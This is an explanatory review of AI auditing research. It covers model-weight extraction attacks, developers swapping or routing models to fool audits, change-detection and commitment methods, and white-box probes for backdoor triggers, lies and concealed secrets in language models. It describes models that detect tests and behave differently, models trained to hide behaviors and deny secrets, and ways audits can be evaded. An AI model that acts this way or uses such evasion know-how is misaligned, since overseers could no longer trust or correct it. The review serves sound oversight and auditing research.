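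The developer can greatly reduce this leak by returning only what the audit uses. To score a written reply, the auditor needs one log-probability per token, not all 32,000.

### Recovering whole networks from raw outputs

Researchers have recovered every layer of some much smaller models. Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As the input changes steadily in one direction, the network's output follows straight lines, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off.

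*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) shows how to work out the weights from these kinks. Suppose a network has two inputs. On one side of a kink, the output rises by 5 for each unit of the first input and by 1 for each unit of the second. On the other side, it rises by 11 and 13. The differences, 6 and 12, come from the neuron that switched, so its two weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. Their scale doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it. Once attackers have the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs and apply the same method to the second.

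The kink does not show on which side the neuron is active. The neuron could be adding 6 and 12 on the second side, or subtracting them on the first. Trying every combination of sides takes exponential time, since 20 neurons have about a million combinations and 256 have about 10⁷⁷. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method in 2024.

The 2020 attack recovered a handwritten-digit recognition network with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. A deeper network with 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can enter any numbers as inputs, and gets the raw output of a network that computes with 64-bit precision.

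*Navigating the Deep* (2025) found that attackers could not recover weights beyond the third hidden layer because of flaws in the 2020 approach, which several later attacks had reused. It corrected these flaws and achieved the first complete polynomial-time extraction of networks of significant depth. Rounding errors remained the main limit.

### When only the label comes back

An image classifier may return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". The closest equivalent for a language model is a service that always returns the most likely next token, without probabilities. An attacker who sees only labels can't measure the slopes of the model's raw output, and for years researchers regarded hiding that output as a defense.

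*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents the first attack that recovers a ReLU network from labels alone. For n neurons in k hidden layers, the attack's computing time grows as n · 2^(n² + n + k). With two hidden layers, this formula gives about 17 million steps for four neurons and about 5 × 10³⁴ for ten. The bound on the number of queries also grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ.

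*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reported a much faster method. The attacker finds a point where the label changes from "dog" to "cat" and moves along the border between the two. The border is flat until a neuron switches on or off, and then it bends. With enough bends from the same neuron, the attacker can work out that neuron's weights up to a scale and a sign.

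To find the sign, the attacker walks away from a bend in both directions. The border usually bends again sooner on the side where the neuron is on, because there the neuron affects later layers. This tendency can be weak. If the border bends sooner on the correct side only 55% of the time, about 920 trials are enough for 99% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

They applied the method to an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. This was a proof of concept, not a complete attack using only queries. When recovering each layer, they assumed they already knew all earlier layers exactly. They also calculated some quantities directly from the network's parameters, and left out the time needed to work out which bends belonged to the same neuron, which they estimated would take weeks. The experiment is good evidence that the individual steps work, but not that an outsider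 could have carried them all out.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) challenged the claim that the attack takes polynomial time. The attacker learns about a neuron only when it switches on or off, and some neurons almost never do. In networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons, Ito, Miura and Todo found that the rarest switches became exponentially rarer with depth. If a neuron switches off for only one random input in ten million, the attacker needs about ten million random queries to see it happen. An auditor would need about as many to find a failure that rare.

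An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing, but missing even one that is always on introduces errors into later layers. Ito and colleagues infer such a neuron's effect from switches in the next layer. The copy then behaves like the original as long as the neuron stays on.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the same group (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) carried out the complete attack on trained networks using only labels. They replaced the walks with a calculation on bends that the attacker has already collected. They compared the two methods on a larger network, with 50 bends per neuron and exact information about everything except the signs. The calculation got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for the walks.

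Their complete attacks were on small networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and took between 5 billion and 106 billion queries. At a thousand queries a second, 106 billion would take more than three years. The copies gave the same label as the originals on at least 98.4% of 100,000 random inputs.

The copies leave out neurons that are on for at most 1% of random inputs. If a trigger worked through one of those neurons, the copy would lack the behavior an auditor most wants to find.

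Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, found a faster way to sort the bends by neuron, which took about a minute for 2,000 bends instead of an estimated 847 hours. They also recovered the two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from labels alone. An earlier attack had recovered the same layers from raw outputs with about a thirteenth as many queries.

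| Response | What the attack recovered | Queries | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | One hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | 3 million | Carlini and colleagues (2020) |
| Raw output | Three hidden layers or fewer, 4,020 parameters | 370,000 | Carlini and colleagues (2020) |
| Raw output | Two convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 160 million | Chen and colleagues (2026) |
| Label only | Two convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2.1 billion | Chen and colleagues (2026) |
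| Label only | Four hidden layers, about 13,500 parameters | 5.3 billion | Ito and colleagues (2026) |
| Label only | Six hidden layers, about 14,100 parameters | 106 billion | Ito and colleagues (2026) |

The LeNet-5 rows give the fairest comparison because they share the same target. The other rows differ in depth and method, not only in the response. Even so, the raw-output attack on the largest of these networks took about 30 queries per parameter, while the label-only attacks took hundreds of thousands or millions. Hiding the raw output therefore greatly increases the number of queries needed for extraction, but does not rule it out.

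### Obstacles to copying a whole chatbot

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why attacks on ReLU networks do not scale to commercial language models. Later work has weakened some of those reasons.

One reason was that language models use other activation functions. The 2020 attack depends on kinks, and smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU have none. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) describes earlier work that handles both functions, and attacks a type of block found in many language models. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) also deals with smooth blocks. Smoothness is therefore no longer a reliable barrier, although an attack on an isolated block is much easier to set up than one on a block deep inside a chatbot.

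Language models also contain components that the older attacks could not handle, such as attention, which lets a model combine information from different parts of a text. Researchers have begun to study these components, for example in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026). A chatbot stacks many of them, and an attacker would have to recover the parameters of each one to copy the whole model.

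A third obstacle was that commercial services return outputs with limited precision. The label-only attacks succeeded even in the extreme case, where a label reduces the whole output to a single choice. However, these attacks still assume that the network itself computes with high precision, whereas commercial models often use 16 bits or fewer.

Model size remains a large obstacle to extraction. LLaMA 7B has about 7,000 times as many parameters as the image classifier in the 2024 proof of concept. Even at 30 queries per parameter, the rate for a network with one hidden layer and raw outputs, extracting LLaMA 7B would take about 210 billion queries. A deep network would probably need many more queries per parameter.

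The remaining obstacle is that a language model accepts only tokens. An attacker has to change the input by tiny amounts to find a kink or follow a border, and there are no inputs between one token and the next. The label-only attacks of 2026 do not address this, because they still rely on the attacker being able to enter any numbers.

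## Does an audit still hold if the developer changes the model afterwards?

An audit describes the model that the auditor queried, and the developer can replace that model afterwards. If the auditor has kept the questions and answers, the new model has to give the same answers to those questions, because the auditor could ask them again. It can answer all other questions however the developer likes.

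*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) gives the example of a social media platform that runs a lenient moderation model during a fairness audit, then goes back to a stricter and possibly biased one. Current regulatory practice makes this easier by requiring auditors to notify platforms in advance. In *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) compare such tricks to the "Diesel gate" scandal, in which a company's cars reduced their emissions when they detected a test.

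### Binding the developer to the result

Yan and Zhang proposed a guarantee against this kind of switch. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model that the developer could switch to without contradicting a recorded answer. Let V be the version space after the audit, μ(h) the audited property of a model h, such as its rate of dangerous replies, and μ̂ the auditor's estimate. The audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if

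|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model h in V.

A single estimate can be within ε of μ for every model in V only if the spread of V, the difference between the highest and lowest values of μ among its models, is at most 2ε. The auditor then reports the midpoint of those two values.

Suppose the auditor of the eight-question chatbot has asked four questions and received four safe replies. If all 256 patterns are possible, the developer can switch to a model that gives the same four replies but answers the other four questions dangerously, so the spread is 50 percentage points. If dangerous replies can only start at some dose and continue at every higher dose, and one of the four questions was about eight tablets, the only model left is the one that answers every question safely, so the spread is 0. The guarantee therefore depends on the hypothesis class, and it fails if the developer switches to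 a model outside that class.

### A game between auditor and developer

To find the smallest number of queries that gives this guarantee, Yan and Zhang describe a game. The auditor picks a question x, and an opponent picks the answer y, which must fit at least one model still in the version space. The auditor wants the game to be short and the opponent wants it to be long. If V[x, y] contains the models in V that answer y to question x, the number of rounds still to play is

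Cost(V) = 0 if the spread of V is at most 2ε, and otherwise

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V[x, y]).

For the nine patterns in which danger starts at some dose or never, if ε is 1/8, the game ends once the possible rates span at most 2/8. The auditor first asks about four tablets. The answer "dangerous" would leave four patterns and "safe" would leave five, so suppose the opponent chooses "safe". The auditor then asks about six tablets. If the opponent chooses "safe" again, three patterns remain, with rates of 0, 1/8 and 2/8, which ends the game. No single question is enough, so the Cost is 2.

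A deterministic auditor needs exactly Cost queries in the worst case to get a manipulation-proof estimate. Yan and Zhang prove that it needs just as many to measure the present model accurately, even if later changes are ignored. If two models fit the answers but have very different rates, the auditor's figure is wrong for one of them, whether or not the developer ever switches. A deterministic procedure that is always accurate is therefore manipulation-proof without extra queries. Random sampling can use far fewer queries, but it loses this protection.

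In an example by Yan and Zhang, a model accepts or rejects applicants from two groups. Every possible model rejects everyone in the first group, so the gap in acceptance rates equals the second group's acceptance rate. Suppose the second group contains 10,000 equally common kinds of applicant, and the model can accept any combination of them. With 24 random queries, the auditor can estimate that group's acceptance rate to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence.

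Suppose the model rejects all 24. The developer can then switch to a model that rejects those 24 and accepts the other 9,976, which raises the acceptance rate to 99.8%. To keep the spread within 50 points, the auditor must query at least 5,000 of the 10,000. In general, with n kinds of applicant and an allowed error of ε, the auditor needs (1 − 2ε)n queries. For an error of 5 points, that is 9,000 queries, compared with 738 to measure only the present model with 95% confidence. With ten million kinds of applicant, the auditor would need nine million queries for the audit to hold after the developer changes the model.

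### What it costs when the class is known

A manipulation-proof audit can need far fewer queries if the hypothesis class H is small. The table gives Yan and Zhang's bounds, ignoring constant factors. X is the set of possible inputs, and M is the maximum number of mistakes a suitable learning method makes while learning any model in H.

| Method | Queries | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | ln\|H\| / ε² | Can exceed the number of inputs when H is very flexible |
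| Best fixed procedure | Cost(H) | Takes too long to compute for large classes |
| Tractable randomized method | Cost(H) · M · ln(\|H\|M/δ) · ln\|X\| | Has to fit new models again and again |

An audit based on random sampling still holds for any changed model that matches the recorded answers, provided the sample is large enough to estimate the rate accurately for every model in the class at once. The changed model has the same rate on the sample as the original, so its true rate must also be close to the estimate. Suppose a lender accepts everyone above some cutoff on a score with a million equally common values. There are about a million possible models, so 3,501 random queries are enough to keep the lender's acceptance rate within 5 percentage points of the estimate, with 95% confidence. An auditor who chooses each query to halve the range of possible cutoffs needs only four queries to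 get within 5 points.

The tractable method starts with a guess at the model. Among the models that agree with the guess on a list of questions, it looks for the two with the highest and lowest values of μ. If those values are more than 2ε apart, it adds questions to separate such models from the guess, and repeats the search until the gap is at most 2ε. It sends the list to the real model only after this search ends. If every answer matches the guess, the audit is finished. Otherwise, the method uses the mismatch to make a new guess, which can happen at most M times.

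Yan and Zhang prove, under a standard assumption about hard problems, that no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate Cost to within a factor of 0.3 ln|H|. If H contains a million models, that factor is about 4. The auditor's plan is a tree of questions that branches at every answer, and finding the shallowest such tree is known to be hard.

### Models that can fit any answers

The savings disappear for very flexible models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a class that contains every possible way of labeling the inputs. They prove that the spread of the gap between two groups is then

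2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried).

An answer about one applicant gives no information about any other. The developer can make the gap as large as possible by accepting everyone in group A whom the auditor did not query and rejecting everyone in group B whom the auditor did not query. Doing the reverse makes the gap as small as possible. The largest and smallest gaps differ by the unqueried share of group A plus the unqueried share of group B, whatever answers the auditor received.

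Only the number of applicants queried in each group therefore matters, so the auditor can pick applicants within each group at random. Suppose there are 300 applicants in group A and 700 in group B. If the auditor queries 10% of each group, the spread is 180 percentage points out of a possible 200. Using all 100 queries on group A reduces it only to 167. To bind the developer to within 5 points, the auditor has to query at least 930 of the 1,000 applicants.

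Godinot and colleagues show how flexibility matters between these extremes using a dictionary model, which stores the answers for m applicants and rejects everyone else. If the auditor queries 10% of each group and sees only rejections, the developer can still hide up to m acceptances among the applicants the auditor did not query. The spread is 24 points when m = 50 and 161 points when m = 500.

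Each acceptance the auditor finds uses up one stored answer, so well-chosen queries help when m is small. Once the dictionary can store more acceptances than there are unqueried applicants in either group, finding a few acceptances no longer constrains the developer. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 queries, the best possible audit did no better than a random one once the dictionary could store more than 70% of the inputs.

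They then tested real classifiers on three datasets of 395 to 22,268 people, covering students, criminal defendants and incomes. They tried 500 settings of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees (many small trees whose outputs add up). They measured each setting's capacity by how well its models could fit random labels, and its manipulability by the average spread after a random audit of 10% of the people. Manipulability rose with capacity. On the student and income data, it approached its maximum for settings whose models could fit any labels.

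On the two larger datasets, the most accurate settings had low capacity and were easy to audit, so an honest developer would tend to choose an auditable model anyway. But a dishonest developer could switch from the most accurate setting to the most manipulable one, which usually reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the student data.

Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, but the theorem shows only that one set of queries cannot constrain the future behavior of a very flexible model. An auditor who can return with new queries is in a much better position.

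### Does the threat apply to hosted language models?

The theory assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same question. A chatbot that samples its replies may answer differently the second time even if nobody has changed it, so one different answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. The auditor has to compare how often the chatbot gives each kind of reply, which takes repeated queries.

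A developer would also find it hard to retrain a language model on some topics without changing its replies on others. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and could then detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages. A secretly retrained model would therefore be unlikely to match all the recorded answers by accident.

However, the developer can keep the old model running and send the audited questions to it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that recognizes likely audit questions, for example by comparing them with a stored list, and uses the advertised model only for those. The whole service then behaves like a dictionary model with a very large memory. A few thousand questions take very little storage, so a developer could easily build the theory's worst case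 around a language model.

An audit can become out of date without anyone trying to deceive the auditor. Most changes have ordinary causes, such as model updates, new hardware and bug fixes. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

No auditor could ask a large language model enough questions to guarantee that the audit's findings will hold after the developer changes the model. It is more realistic to check whether the service still runs the model that the auditor examined.

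### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao and colleagues test this by collecting one set of replies from the service and another from a trusted copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date. For pairs of replies to the same prompt, they count the positions where both have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, replies from different sets should match about as often as replies within one set. The auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and repeat the count to see how large a difference chance alone could produce.

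The test used 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt from each source, with each reply up to 50 tokens long. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% for copies that were quantized (stored their weights at lower precision) or carried a hidden watermark. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 as different from the weights that Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1.

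A provider can weaken this test by using a different model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of replies from a quantized model and the rest from the original, the test detected the mixture only about as often as it raised false alarms. They also point out that an honest provider can fail the test by running the same model on different software.

*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with both problems. Honest providers choose their own temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties, and these choices shift all of a service's replies together. A substitute model produces individual replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. The auditor scores each reply with a local copy of the advertised model, finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the replies that are still extremely unlikely at that temperature. The auditor flags the service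 if it finds more of these replies than honest settings would normally produce.

To run *API-TAIL*, the auditor needs 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and a few minutes of computing. When 10% of the replies came from a substitute, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted and calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, detected no 10% substitutions with 200 requests. In one setting, however, *API-TAIL* never caught a 10% substitution by the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests.

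*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried to distinguish model substitutions from honest adjustments using 80 samples. Its test flagged 78% of complete substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes, but it also flagged 61% of switches between low and high reasoning effort within the same model. An alarm from such a test should therefore lead to a further audit, but it does not prove deception.

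### Detecting small changes cheaply

Log-probabilities make such tests far cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" and asked for one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the test averages them over ten requests on each of two dates and compares the averages. It could often detect a single step of fine-tuning.

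Across 290 slightly altered versions of five models, this test scored 0.915 and the test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities and $146 with the text-based test.

The researchers also monitored 189 commercial services, for a combined 42.8 years of observation, and found 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per service per year. They contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not share details. The main limitation is that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned log-probabilities.

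*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) later came close to the same accuracy using text alone. Its method looks for prompts at which two tokens tie for first place. If an update raises one token's logit by 0.01, then at a temperature of 1 that token's share of the draws between the two rises only from 50% to 50.25%, and the auditor would need well over 100,000 samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update takes the token from being drawn as often as the other to being drawn about 22,000 times as often, so a few samples reveal the change.

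Their test first searches for five such prompts and collects 50 reference samples of each. Each check then takes 15 queries, three per prompt. The test scored about 0.9 on a similar benchmark, and hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The next best text-only method scored 0.88 and cost $67. They found usable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial services.

Monitoring 53 services for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. The method needs control over the temperature, so it would not work as designed on a model like Claude Fable 5.2, because Anthropic tells users to omit that setting.

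These tests detect that a model has changed, but not whether the audited property has changed. An auditor could run one every day and repeat the full audit only after an alarm. A clean result gives little protection against a provider that recognizes the test, and a test that sends the letter "x" every hour and requests one token is easy to recognize.

### Unannounced queries

If a provider remembers old questions, the auditor's simplest remedy is to draw new ones from real use for each round and send them through ordinary customer accounts. The provider cannot prepare answers in advance, so each round measures the rate of whatever model is running at the time. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes the usual 738 queries per round. For 95% confidence that all 52 weekly estimates are that accurate, each round takes 1,529 queries, or about 79,500 a year.

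The timing must be unpredictable too. If a developer runs a worse model on one day in ten, 29 checks on randomly chosen days have a 95% chance of including at least one such day. Regular audits announced in advance might miss all of those days. Unannounced checks may require a change in regulatory practice as well as a larger budget.

### Private knowledge

An auditor can also use knowledge that the developer does not have. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* studies an auditor who compares the model's answers with a labeled dataset. Suppose the auditor of a social media platform has 500 posts that clearly break the platform's rules. A model made lenient for the audit will probably allow many of them, and the auditor will be able to detect the manipulation from the model's unusually poor accuracy.

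The auditor must keep the dataset private, because a platform that knew the 500 posts could remove exactly those and be lenient with all others. Since the platform sees every question it receives, the auditor may also need new examples for each audit, which is expensive when experts must label them.

Auditors can also need fewer queries if the developer gives them information about the model, such as a lender's declaration that its model is linear. But Le Merrer and Tredan warn that each such assumption gives the developer another opportunity to cheat. They argue that auditors need outside means of checking these declarations, such as legal powers to access data on the company's servers.

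### Committing to the weights

A developer could instead commit to a particular model before the audit. It would run the file of weights through a cryptographic hash function and publish the result, a short string that identifies the file without revealing the weights. Nobody can feasibly find a different file that produces the same string, so the developer cannot later pass off other weights as the audited ones.

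The fingerprint alone does not show that customers' replies come from those weights, so the developer also has to link each reply to the commitment. A zero-knowledge proof can do this by showing that a computation used the committed weights without revealing them. Chauvin and colleagues report that one proof system, zkLLM, takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is far too slow for every reply. Secure hardware that certifies what it is running is much faster. In a test on a small Llama model, Cai and colleagues found that such hardware reduced total output by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once.

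Spot checks would reduce the number of proofs. If the developer uses another model for 1% of replies, an auditor who demands proofs for 299 randomly chosen replies has a 95% chance of picking at least one that the developer cannot prove came from the audited model. At five minutes per proof, that would take about 25 hours of computing. The auditor must choose the replies only after the developer has sent them, or the developer could use the audited model for just those.

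The developer's commitment has to cover the system prompt, the filters and the sampling settings as well as the weights. On three occasions in 2025, users of X received replies from a version of Grok with a modified system prompt, and a fingerprint of the weights would not have changed. Even a complete commitment does not help if the model detects tests and behaves differently in them.

A commitment also can't distinguish minor or beneficial changes from harmful ones. Rounding the weights slightly to save memory produces a new fingerprint even if the replies hardly change, and so does a security fix. After each update, the developer has to publish a new commitment and the auditor has to decide how much of the audit to repeat.

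## Does access to weights find what queries miss?

A developer can commit to a set of weights without showing them to anyone. Whether auditors should see the weights depends on how many faults they could find with them but would miss with queries alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that the weights help a great deal. It compares a black-box audit to judging software without reading or changing its source code. An auditor with the weights can search for failures with gradients, study the model's activations and fine-tune the model.

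Suppose the auditor wants to find a question that draws a particular dangerous reply from the medical chatbot. With log-probabilities, the auditor can measure how likely a question makes that reply, change one token and measure again. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token question allows about two million such changes. With the weights, the auditor can calculate the gradient, use it to roughly estimate the effect of each of these changes at once, and then test only the most promising. This method, like other guided searches, does not help if only the exact trigger makes the dangerous reply more likely.

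Interpretability tools translate activations into concepts that people can recognize, which may reveal something that the chatbot represents internally but that does not appear in its replies. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that do not appear in ordinary tests, and it lets the auditor see what customers could turn the model into.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation, internal test results and deployment details. With this information, auditors can aim their tests at likely faults and trace a fault to the data or decision that caused it. Neither benefit requires the weights, so the argument for this access is separate from the argument for white-box access.

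### A theorem for auditors who can see the activations

Srivastava, whose lower bounds concern auditors who see only outputs, also has a theorem about an auditor with the weights. This auditor uses a probe, a classifier that inspects the model's internals on each input and guesses whether the input contains the trigger. If the probe flags a share α₁ of the inputs with the trigger and correctly passes a share α₀ of the others, its quality is

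γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for guessing. According to the theorem, the auditor can estimate the model's expected loss in use to within ε, with probability at least 1 − η, from

m ≥ 18/(γ²ε²) · ln(12/η)

inputs from real use and the same number of test inputs.

A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input has a γ of 0.8. If ε and η are both 0.05, the auditor needs 18/(0.64 × 0.0025) × ln 240, or about 61,700, inputs from each source. The formula does not depend on how rare the trigger is in tests, and Srivastava concludes that white-box access gets around the barrier that rare triggers create for black-box auditors.

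However, the theorem does not isolate the value of the weights, because Srivastava's definitions also let white-box auditors, but not black-box auditors, use inputs from real deployment. With those inputs and a score for each reply, a black-box auditor could reach the same accuracy with only 738 queries by averaging the scores.

The theorem's estimate also contains an error. Suppose the trigger appears in 10% of real inputs, and the model replies dangerously to all of those and no others, so the true loss is 10%. With the 90% probe, Srivastava's formulas give an estimate of 1.2%, however many inputs the auditor collects, because the formulas leave out how many inputs the probe flagged. An auditor who scores the replies to real inputs can fix this by weighting the flagged and unflagged groups by size. The probe then cancels out of the calculation, leaving the plain average of the scores.

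A probe can still reduce the number of replies the doctor has to mark, but not the number of queries. If one real question in 100,000 names the rare drug and the chatbot always answers it dangerously, the doctor has to mark about 300,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If the doctor marks only the replies that the 90% probe flags, about 33,000 are enough. If the probe wrongly flagged only one ordinary question in 1,000, about 340 would be enough. In both cases the auditor has to run about 330,000 questions through the model.

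The theorem assumes that the auditor already has a probe and knows its error rates. Getting a probe may be the hardest part, because an auditor who has never seen the trigger has no examples to train it on. Some backdoor defenses look for a cluster of unusual activations or a regular pattern in the weights. Srivastava points out that a trigger scattered by a hash function produces no such cluster, and that a cryptographic trigger need not leave such a pattern.

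Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe a more general hierarchy of access in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. They consider a predictor that gives each person a probability, such as the chance of surviving an illness, and an observer who tries to tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with those probabilities. The hierarchy has four levels: the observer has no access to the predictor, sees its predictions for the people in the sample, can query it about anyone, or can read its code. Srivastava's passive, adaptive and white-box auditors correspond to the last three levels.

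An auditor with a model's weights can run the model on any input, and so can do everything a black-box auditor can. It is harder to say whether an auditor with limited computing power can learn anything more from the weights. Under cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behavior is provably undetectable to such an auditor even with the weights.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

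Goyal and colleagues simulated audits to compare deeper access with more queries and more computing power on three tasks. They used the number of parameters in each auditor's neural network, from 500 to 200,000, to represent its computing power. The auditors first saw only the model's output, then also the logit or a summary of the log-probabilities, and then the hidden layers, added one at a time starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination of access, queries and computing power 64 times with different random choices.

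The table gives their results. The score for detecting manipulation and lies is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest auditors |
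| Detect a response taken from a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Score rises by 0.19 on average | Little gain beyond about 100 |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | Last hidden layer adds 0.13, each earlier one at most 0.01 | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |

More computing power reduced the error in estimating the gap by 0.02 to 0.10, but made little difference to the other two tasks. The hidden layer closest to the input helped auditors detect manipulation, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. To detect lies, the hidden layer closest to the output was almost enough on its own.

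For lie detection, extra queries did not make up for missing access on average. Auditors with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while those with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. Auditors with both the hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. The benefit depended on the model. From the text alone, auditors scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, where more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers.

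These results may overstate how well activations reveal lying. In the training examples, a system prompt told the model either to lie or to be truthful. The auditors did not see that prompt, but the model's activations could carry traces of it. An auditor with access to hidden layers might have detected the instruction instead of the lie, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor looking for an unknown kind of lie should expect a score closer to 0.67.

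The experiments also leave much of Casper and colleagues' argument untested, because auditors had access to activations at most and could not use gradients, fine-tune the model or read its training data. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to weights and training data.

### Small networks with planted flaws

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested access by letting an AI agent decide what to ask. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted an artificial relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that starts to rise once a laboratory value passes 6. The agent, GPT-6 Astra, then audited the networks by running its own code. In some runs the code had access to the network's weights, and in others only to its predictions.

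The agent recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, 12 of which used predictions alone. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Another network underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65, and the agent found this group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them.

Access to the weights was much less useful when the agent could not run code. It found one kind of planted relationship in only one of three runs when a network's 3,457 weights were printed in its prompt. Liu and Yang conclude that the ability to compute mattered, rather than access to the weights.

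However, their design favored queries. The agent could make a practically unlimited number, and each returned a precise score instead of a yes or no. The networks had at most 20 inputs and responded to them smoothly, so they had no narrow trigger that queries could miss. Liu and Yang also cite an experiment by Nusrat and Nusrat in which an AI auditor without tools did worse with a small number of queries than with weights. Weights may therefore help most when an auditor can make only a few queries.

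In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the same researchers repeated the test with models trained on data from real stroke patients. They planted a flaw in 24 of 32 models, and GPT-6 Astra, using only the models' predictions, found it in 69 of 72 runs. A script written with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw found all 24.

False alarms were a bigger problem than missed flaws. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the irregularities were real but too small to count. Liu and Yang gave the agent the weights of only two networks. The agent's description explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions with the weights and 94.7% without them, which suggests that the weights add little to a general description of such a network. Neither network had a planted flaw, so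 this comparison does not show whether the weights help find one.

### Language models with planted secrets

A language model can receive far more inputs than a clinical network, so an auditor querying it is more likely to miss something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The secret was a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller model, tried to guess the secret.

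The best method was a conditional query, in which the auditor wrote the start of the reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With this method, or by having the model write the user's next message, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the gender. Tools that read the activations also helped, but less. When a model refuses a direct question, it may not need to represent the secret, so the activations may not contain it. None of the methods worked well for the secret word on direct questions.

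Cywiński and colleagues also found that their training method could distort the comparison. In an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word models only on material related to the secret, which biased the activations towards the word and made the white-box tools look unrealistically effective. In the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit succeeded if any of the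 agent's ten guesses was right.

| What the agent could do besides chat with the model | Audits that found the behavior |
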